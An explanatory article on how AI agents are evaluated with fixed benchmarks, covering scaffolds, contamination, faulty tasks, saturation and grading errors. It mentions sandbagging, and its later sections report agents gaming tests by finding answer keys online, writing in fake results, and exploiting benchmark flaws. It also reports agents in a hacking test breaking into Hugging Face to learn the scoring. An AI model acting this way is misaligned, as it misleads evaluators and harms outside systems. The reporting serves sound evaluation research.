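# Testing AI agents with fixed benchmarks: robustness, hidden capability and the effect of scaffolds

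## What a benchmark score says about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model working inside software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or exchanging messages with a customer. Developers, buyers and safety researchers judge agents largely by static benchmarks. A static benchmark tests every agent on the same fixed set of tasks, with the same environment and grading rule. The result is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solved. Leaderboards tend to print that percentage beside the name of a model, although it depends on more than the model.

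The model is the trained language model alone, which takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot execute anything. The scaffold is the software that makes up for these limits. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory handling, and the control logic that decides when to call the model again and when to stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, assembling context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking results.

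An agent is a model together with its scaffold, which many people call a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, grew out of one author's frustration with conflicting explanations of the two words. "Harness" can also mean the code and machines that launch an agent on tasks, record what it does and grade it. This evaluation software is separate from the scaffold, but a reader may be unable to tell a fault in one from a fault in the other by looking at the final score alone.

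### One run, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-made task. A user had reported that passing `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function `kernS` crashed it, with an error about a variable that had no value yet. The agent gets the text of the report and the SymPy code from before the fix, but not the tests that will be used to grade its work.

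The evaluation software sets up the environment and launches the agent. The scaffold then builds a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of this prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, a description of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory, and finally the request itself. The model returns either a closing message or a request to use a tool. Here it would probably request a shell command that prints the file containing `kernS`. This request is only text, and nothing happens on the machine until the scaffold runs the command. The scaffold then adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Once the prompt includes the code, the model might request an edit, and after that a short script to check that the crash is gone. The scaffold carries out each action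 and returns the result in the same way.

The prompt grows with every step, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version. Late in a long run, the information available to the model therefore depends partly on what the scaffold kept.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, supplies a standard agent with its evaluation software. The model in this agent ends a run by calling a submit tool. If it stops using tools without submitting, it gets a message asking it to continue or submit, according to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*. If the model never submits, the run ends when the agent uses up its token budget, a cap on the number of tokens (word fragments) it may process. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* uses roughly 500,000 tokens per task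 as its example.

For the SymPy bug, the grader then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. Tests in the first group failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it. One of them checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the reported input. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and are there to catch edits that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, whatever it wrote in its closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The transcript, the full record of the run, may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

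A question-and-answer test needs little of this machinery. One example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the whole test as a prompt template, a question and four possible answers. The model replies once and a script picks out the letter. Testers still disagree about the template, but when Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on one open model, the average scores only ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

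The result of an agent test also depends on the tools, the environment, the loop and the budget, and over a long chain of steps an early mistake can spoil later ones. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic calls such tests "end-to-end system tests" and says it has noticed, but not properly measured, that pass rates shift with the time of day. The likely cause is that the service hosting the model slows down under heavy traffic.

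### Five benchmarks

Five static benchmarks appear often in research on agents, and they differ most in what the agent must produce for the grader.

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks like the SymPy one, all from real bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests grade the edited code.
- Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a technical job to finish, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.
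- GAIA, from Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, has 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, most of which need browsing, file reading or several tools, and the grader looks for a near-exact match with one short answer.
- τ-bench, from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, casts the agent as a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline, with a second language model playing the customer, and the grader checks the final state of the company's database and whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know.
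- CORE-Bench, from Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, has 270 tasks in which the agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data, then answer questions about the output.

A "static" benchmark has fixed tasks and a fixed grading rule, but its runs can still differ. In τ-bench, a model generates the customer's lines afresh on each run, so the wording of the same request varies. Agents tested on GAIA use the live web, which changes, so some questions specify a date to help keep the answer stable (one asks about butterfat standards as Wikipedia reported them in 2020). Models also choose their words with some randomness, so the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

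### Three questions behind one number

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), where M is the model and H the scaffold. They complain that people read the score as a fact about the model, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a fact about the agent someone is going to deploy, and they argue that only the last reading is well defined. They also make the more contentious claim that scaffolds often matter more than models. The notation is useful whether or not that claim is true, because it separates three questions that people try to answer with a single score.

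One question is how good the model is compared with other models. To find out, a tester holds H fixed and varies M. The full SWE-bench leaderboard accepts any system, but the website also has a view in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop with a shell and no other tools. This second view ranks models fairly under mini-SWE-agent but not quite in general, because even a bare loop involves design choices. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's written reply, while version 2 uses the structured tool requests that newer models support. According to the site, scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

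A company about to deploy an agent instead needs to know how good that agent is as deployed. The right measure is B(M, H) for that one pair, and the company doesn't need to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. But H has to be the scaffold customers will get. Anthropic advises that the agent under test should work roughly as the production agent does, which rules out using a leaderboard score for the same model in a different scaffold.

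The remaining question is how much this model could do at most, which is the largest value of B(M, H) over every scaffold that someone could feasibly build. Safety assessors care about this maximum because a dangerous ability is still dangerous if it takes a clever scaffold to bring it out. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified partly for such assessments, and warned that assessors must allow for improvements outsiders add later. It noted that GPT-4's score on an easier version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The 2.7% may have been accurate for that early agent, but it underestimated what GPT-4 could do by a factor of ten.

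Elicitation is researchers' term for pushing a score towards that maximum. It includes better prompts, tools and scaffolds, more computing power, and fine-tuning, which is some further training. Fine-tuning also changes M, so it fits the notation only loosely. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. Nobody observes the maximum, so the size of the gap is always an estimate.

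### Why success and failure carry different weight

If an agent repairs the SymPy bug, the tester knows that the model can fix it, since one working setup is enough to prove that. Showing that the model cannot fix the bug would require ruling out every feasible setup, and a failed run tests only one.

A failed run also has many possible causes. The scaffold may have lacked a tool the task needed, or dropped an important file from the model's context. The budget may have run out two steps from the end. The hosting service may have returned errors. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models and counted every such error as a wrong answer, some companies scored substantially lower for that reason alone. (For the results it publishes, Epoch AI clears the errors first.) The task may be faulty. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model scores 0% over many runs, the most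 likely explanation is a broken task. The grader may reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

An agent's failure on a task is some evidence that it lacks the ability, and the evidence gets stronger as the tester rules out other explanations. If a second model solves the task in the same scaffold with the same budget, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one solution. The first model may still have failed because the scaffold suits the second model better.

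An agent can pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to test. The grader may be too lenient; Yao and colleagues concede that a τ-bench agent can pass after issuing a refund the customer never confirmed, which breaks the shop's rules. Some tests can be passed by guessing, so Siegel and colleagues gave every CORE-Bench task at least one question that a guess will not answer. The most awkward case is an agent that remembers the solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's later history. That run demonstrates recall, which will not carry over to a bug that nobody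 has fixed yet. So a success proves that the agent can pass this task under this setup, but finding out how it passed requires reading the transcript.

### Robustness and latent capability

An ordinary score leaves out two properties of agents. The first is robustness, which is how well performance holds when conditions change in ways that should not matter to the task. Yao and colleagues want a booking agent to cope with "small changes in the conversation flow that should not affect the end outcome". One of their simulated customers wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and will settle for whichever saves more money if the shop allows only one. Only one change to the database is correct, and a robust agent makes it however the customer phrases the request.

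Latent capability is what a model can do under some feasible setup but does not show in the test as run. GPT-4 had a lot of latent capability in its early scaffold.

To measure robustness, a tester keeps the agent fixed and varies its surroundings, such as the wording of a request, the order in which facts arrive, or whether a tool occasionally returns an error. The tester then measures how far the score drops, on average or in the worst case. Testing for latent capability involves keeping the task fixed and changing the agent, with new prompts, better tools or a larger budget, and counting only the best result. One success in ten setups is a poor record for an agent that has to serve customers, but it is enough to show that the model has the ability, provided the transcript shows the agent did the work.

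An agent may be able to complete a task but not do so reliably. In the original τ-bench experiments of 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on an average run, but its chance of completing the same task in all of eight runs was only about 25%. The opposite case, in which a stable score hides what the model can do, is easier to miss. If an agent's scaffold withholds a tool the tasks require, the agent fails them all in the same way every time, and its score barely moves when the wording changes. That score reveals almost nothing about what the model could do with the tool.

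The word "feasible" in the definition of latent capability is open to interpretation. A scaffold that any programmer could write in an afternoon clearly counts. Fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples is feasible for the developer, and for anyone once the model's weights are public, but not for an outsider who can only send it prompts. Two assessors can therefore agree on the result of every run and still disagree about what a model is capable of, if one has the developer in mind and the other an outsider.

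## How fixed task sets lose their value: leaked answers, faulty tasks and ceilings

Testers keep the tasks in a static benchmark unchanged so that they can compare new agents with older ones. Over time, the answers can end up in the text that developers train new models on, and mistakes in the tasks remain until someone looks for them. Agents also improve until they solve nearly every task, and the score then no longer separates good agents from better ones. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding tasks that includes the SymPy bug, had all of these problems within two years.

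### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 by cleaning up the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 of its tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any faults they flagged. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these hard tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500.

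The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one change to SymPy fixed three separate bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two. A further 5.1% had other faults.

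An agent that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best agent at the time already scored 80.9%, so it failed about 96 tasks, and most of those could have been faulty. As agents improve on any benchmark with some faulty tasks, those tasks make up a growing share of the ones left unsolved.

Scores kept rising despite the faulty tasks. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%, which leaves about 22 failures. Even if all of those failures were on faulty tasks, the model passed about 60 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some answers correctly, since a programmer who knew pylint well might have guessed the name `get_annotation`. The reviewers may also have been too harsh. OpenAI attributes the rising scores to models' increasing exposure to the answers in training.

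### How answers leak, and how testers find out

Benchmark answers can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating. Researchers call this contamination. The SWE-bench tasks come from public GitHub projects, where anyone can read the bug report, the discussion, the fix and the later release notes. Developers train models on that kind of material. People also post benchmarks online together with their solutions. A benchmark's makers can lock their files with a password or add a "canary string", a unique marker that lets developers filter the files out of training data, but neither precaution helps much when the original fix is in a public repository.

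OpenAI tested for leaks by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task. GPT-5 was given the task and the human developers' fix, and had 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. One judge model rated the responses, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including line numbers, from just the task's ID number. OpenAI published examples like these without a count, so the test shows that leaks exist but not how many points they add to a score.

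Anthropic has tried to estimate how memorized answers affect scores. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of the technical report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model compares each fix with the human one and estimates the probability that the fix came from memory. Identical code and distinctive comments count as evidence, but overlap that any competent programmer would produce does not. Anthropic then filtered out the suspicious fixes, and *Section 6*, from the same set of summaries, reports that the results held up at every threshold.

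That is decent evidence that memorised fixes do not explain the whole rise. But the method checks for copied code, so it could miss a model that remembers only a detail, like the parameter GPT-5.2 recalled, and writes the rest itself.

Developers can also raise scores without leaked answers. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that developers study what makes popular benchmark tasks hard and then train on similar material, so scores rise faster than usefulness. This is plausible, but Microsoft offers no measurement of it, and none of the tests above would detect it.

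### The replacement had faults too

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as a harder benchmark meant to resist contamination. Its 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which Scale AI hoped would deter developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups. Using its interrogation method, OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro.

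However, keeping the answers out of training data does not improve the tests. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. In two reviews, AI agents under human supervision had found 200 broken tasks and engineers had found 249. Some faults make a task too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common issue picked by the engineers was that the tests let incomplete fixes through.

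The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that tracks scores, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.0% in Anthropic's own tests. The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard, where every model runs in the same scaffold, was 61.5% in September, according to Morph (2026), but that leaderboard covers a different selection of models.

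If the 93.0% refers to the public tasks, the agent failed only 7% of them and must have passed most of the broken ones. Lenient tests can account for some of those passes, but the rest need another explanation, such as lucky guesses, memorized answers or an overly strict audit. Agents can also find answers during the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

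### FrontierMath Tier 4 reaches its ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI mostly keeps private. The agent can run Python code and submits its answer as a short program, which a script checks. Tier 4, the hardest part, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, many of which had taken a professional mathematician weeks to prepare. The best score at launch was about 5%. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, Epoch AI once warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

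Part of that climb came from corrections to the test. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven were removed. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings mostly unchanged.

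Faulty tasks may also have misled forecasters. When GPT-5 was among the leading models, Epoch AI ran it 32 times on FrontierMath, added the results of other models, and guessed that the combined score would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician might also have scored no more than about 70%.

Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems, so even a much better model could solve only one more. A ceiling like this can hide large differences between models. Claude Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Epoch AI describes how people nonetheless concluded that the two had similar hacking abilities, partly because many of the benchmarks they used were close to saturated.

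### How much 50 tasks can tell

Chance also has a large effect on scores from small benchmarks. Suppose an agent solves 35 of 50 tasks, or 70%, and the tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool of similar ones. The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks, which gives √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 13 points, so the agent's true success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. With 500 tasks, the margin at the same score would be about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

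Suppose a second agent solves 40 of the same 50 tasks. The strength of the evidence that it is better depends on how many tasks each agent solved that the other didn't, which leaderboard totals don't show. If the second agent solved everything the first did and five more, the split is five to zero, and two equally good agents would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. If it gained ten tasks and lost five, they would produce one at least as lopsided about 30% of the time.

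GPT-5 Pro's results on the original Tier 4 show how much chance can matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs, one in the ChatGPT web app and one in Epoch AI's usual scaffold. The model solved six problems in each run, for a score of 13%, but eight different problems across the two runs.

The simple formula is unreliable near 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 correct out of 41, an exact method gives an interval from 87% to 99.9%, which includes Claude Fable 5's score of 90.2%, or 37 out of 41. Even if GPT-6 Astra solved the same 37 problems and three more, that would be weak evidence that it is better at mathematics.

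Leaderboards also differ in what their printed margins of error mean, so readers need to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19% plus or minus 6 points, which matches one standard error. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard prints 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide as one-standard-error margins for the same data. Both probably understate the uncertainty about performance on tasks outside the benchmark, because benchmark tasks are not a random sample. SWE-bench Verified covers only 12 projects, and an agent that solves one task from a project will probably solve others from it.

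### What a fixed environment leaves out

OpenAI points out that the people who wrote the bug reports in SWE-bench often had long discussions with the project's maintainers before anyone settled on a fix. A programmer working on pylint could have asked what to call the new function, but the agent can't ask anyone. Some of the "faulty" tasks are therefore ordinary requests with the discussion removed.

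Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wants testers to evaluate the user and the AI system together. Brodsky reports in *Beyond the leaderboard* that Sap thinks systems fail over several turns of conversation, and Sap's research found that models frequently fail when people write in dialect or informal language. τ-bench simulates a customer, but a customer who really changed their mind halfway through would want a different result from the one the grader expects.

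Designers of web tests can use frozen copies of sites or the live web, and both have drawbacks. A frozen copy of a shop never changes its layout or runs out of stock, so it doesn't test how an agent handles such changes. Live sites do change, which means that agents tested six months apart have not taken the same test.

Benchmarks also leave out unfamiliar tools. Microsoft lists a company's private code libraries, its coding conventions and the dozen extensions that take up space in the model's context as missing. It also lists running code, reading the errors and trying again, but this is wrong for agents, which spend most of a typical SWE-bench run doing these things. There is some evidence that the narrow choice of tasks matters. Amazon extended SWE-bench to Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, and Brodsky reports that performance dropped sharply outside Python, especially on tasks that required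 changes to several files.

### Fresh tasks, private tasks and unsolved problems

The obvious remedy for leaked answers is to keep writing new questions. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses ten new problems for each batch. In October 2026 it gave five systems 24 hours each, and 30 experts met to grade the results. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, a scaffold called ProofCouncil running GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and that Astra on its own solved seven. Each had solved two fewer in the previous batch. The higher scores may reflect better systems or easier problems, and telling which would require running the older systems on the new batch. With only ten problems, Astra's score of 70% has a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so even a new set can be close to its ceiling when it is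 first used.

A model's score can drop sharply on new tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorization may explain much of the difference, but the new tasks may also be harder, and the two scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

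Altered copies of old tasks are meant to avoid this problem by changing the details, but they work only if they are as hard as the originals. Anthropic chooses its method based on whether it can build such copies. It left MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, out of its Mythos Preview results because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination.

Private test sets have a better record, and FrontierMath allows a direct check on whether access to the problems helps. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. This gives no sign that access created an unfair advantage, though Epoch AI does not consider the difference statistically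 significant, and 48 problems are again too few to settle much.

Outsiders cannot spot mistakes in benchmark problems that are kept secret. FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, and the major correction came 19 months later. According to Sina, the correction began after OpenAI, which had access to the problems, noticed more errors than expected. The tester also has to send private problems to whichever company hosts the model. Epoch AI ran one DeepSeek model through a different host, Fireworks, for data security.

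Memorised answers are less useful in interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and infer their rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves more of its earlier reasoning. Interactive tests can therefore saturate too, and whether ARC-AGI-3 has done so depends on the scaffold.

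Epoch AI's newest remedy is to use problems that nobody has solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An agent must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A model cannot have memorised a solution if its training data ends before anyone found one. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run. Four other models solved none, so the test separates them no better than a saturated one would.

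The protection is also temporary. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved, though no model it had tested was trained on data recent enough to include the solutions. When later models are, Epoch AI plans to leave out the problems solved before each model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest. This will shrink the sample and increase the margin of error.

### The case for fixed sets

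AI companies have announced impressive solutions to open problems, usually without saying how many problems they tried or what the attempts cost. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study. If the problems are chosen in advance and every model gets the same budget, readers can see what share of the problems each model solves. Grading also takes little human effort when a computer can check the answers, whereas First Proof needed 30 experts over two days to grade five systems on ten problems.

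A fixed set also lets testers correct old results. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem and rescored the answers it had already collected. It also found a fault in the wording of a second problem and reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10%. Scores can still be compared over time if the tester keeps track of such changes. The rise from 5% to 97.6% doesn't meet this condition, because the first score comes from the uncorrected problems and the second from the corrected ones.

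A contaminated benchmark still has some use, because leaked answers raise scores. Microsoft recommends public benchmarks for ruling out weak models and for catching new versions that have got worse. Epoch AI similarly says that if a later model fails one of its Erdős problems that an earlier model solved, this is presumably evidence that the later model is weaker at mathematics, even if the solution has been public for months.

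## Errors in grading and in the software that runs the test

A new task with a secret answer and a clear description can still produce a wrong result. The evaluation software has to start the agent, detect when it has finished, compare its work with a standard, and record a pass or a fail. If any of these steps fails, a correct run can count as a failure, or an incorrect one as a success.

### Graders built around one solution

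Most coding benchmarks take their tests from the human developers' fix. After its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI pointed out that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define what every valid solution must do. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that such grading is fair only when the task description effectively requires the agent to make the same design decisions as the original developers. The pylint task does not meet that condition because its description leaves out the function name.

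Tests like these can also be too lenient. Gorinova and colleagues cite an experiment that re-examined fixes SWE-bench had accepted. Of these, 7.8% failed other tests written by the projects' developers, and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. A difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, so 7.8% is the safer estimate of how many were wrong. Gorinova and colleagues propose testing for properties that any correct solution must have, or comparing the agent's code with several independent implementations.

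Strict grading also causes errors outside coding. CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific papers, accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval calculated from three manual runs of each paper's code. For some papers, all three runs gave the same number, so the interval had no width and an agent could fail over a tiny rounding difference. Other questions had more than one valid reading.

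These errors came to light in December 2025. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the maintainers re-graded eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth, whose dataset had disappeared from the web. The score of Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, rose from 78% to 95%. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20%, and hardly anyone noticed the errors. As on SWE-bench Verified, the errors mattered more as agents improved. Because the maintainers checked Opus 4.5's answers in particular, its 95% is not comparable with older scores from the uncorrected grader.

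### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic test results with human judgement. It took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. Each task had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks in a basic scaffold, without seeing the tests that would be used to grade its work. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions, each from a different task, and judged whether the project could adopt the code without substantial extra work.

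The agent passed the tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its runs. None of the 15 submissions was ready to merge, although four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

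Four submissions are very few, and the judges did not maintain either project. METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed both problems. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) from five models, covering 95 tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code, and asked them to overlook missing tests.

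The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. To account for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores averaged 35 percentage points below the automatic ones before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that passes the tests.

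METR also checked whether the tests reject valid code, by showing maintainers code that had failed the tests on 27 tasks. The maintainers found valid code on only one task. That is a lower rate than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but 27 tasks from three projects are too small a sample to be conclusive.

How much the 24 points matter depends on how the score is used. A company that wants code it can merge should expect a much lower success rate than the benchmark score. A safety assessor who wants to know whether a model can fix a bug at all can ignore the complaints about style, but not the fixes that maintainers found did not work. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

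### Passing without doing the work

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project, runs many models on nine agent benchmarks and publishes the transcripts. The HAL team searched 1,634 transcripts from three of these benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find specified behaviour (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2026).

The questions in AssistantBench should require a long web search. In eight cases the agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On CORE-Bench and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

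HAL also found a leak in a τ-bench scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. The scaffold puts worked examples into the model's prompt, and some of these were real benchmark tasks. HAL noticed only after paying for the runs, and withdrew the results. The leak did not help every model. On tasks that involve the airline's database, GPT-4.1 scored 51% in the withdrawn runs and 29% in another scaffold without the leaked examples, but DeepSeek V3 scored 22% with the examples and 38% without them (Liu, 2026, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*).

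The transcripts also showed that in about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle that had little to do with its ability, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway. Agents on AssistantBench are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but HAL's scaffold for the benchmark gave them a different instruction. As a result, some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

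In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. All ten were exploitable, and on nine of them an agent could get a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The team then patched four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four had none left after at most three rounds of patching. However, the team tested the patches with the same automated tool that had found the flaws, so a different attacker might still get through.

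The Berkeley result shows that agents can get high scores without doing any work, but it doesn't show that the agents on leaderboards did so. There is other evidence that agents cheat. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, in the same month, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

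### Runs that the software never graded

HAL's own results contained a different kind of error, one not caused by an agent cheating. HAL tests models on the airline tasks of τ-bench in two scaffolds, Tool-Calling, which was built for the benchmark, and the Generalist, which also runs on other benchmarks. Across the nine models that ran in both, the Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. This gap appears to show that a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy.

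Liu traced the gap to when grading starts. The τ-bench grader runs only after the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as one that transfers the customer to a human colleague, or after the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often does its work, sends the customer a closing message and exits. The customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never runs and the software records a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

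Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions from the ungraded runs, without running any model again, and graded the results with the benchmark's own rule. This raised the Generalist's accuracy from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling.

Much of this gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. The grader generally passes these if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass too. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, but those extra passes are more convincing because the agent had made the required change in all 23 of the rescued runs. The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight, though most of the remaining gaps are small and each is based on only 40 to 82 Generalist runs. The corrected data therefore no longer support a large penalty for generality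 on this benchmark, but they do not show that the two scaffolds are equally good.

Many of HAL's cost figures were also wrong. When one piece of software passes a model call on to another, HAL's logging tool can record the call twice, and HAL added up both records. The reported cost was exactly double the true one in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 appears on the leaderboard at $149.98 but cost $74.99. Because the error did not affect every run equally, a reader comparing two agents by price could pick the wrong one.

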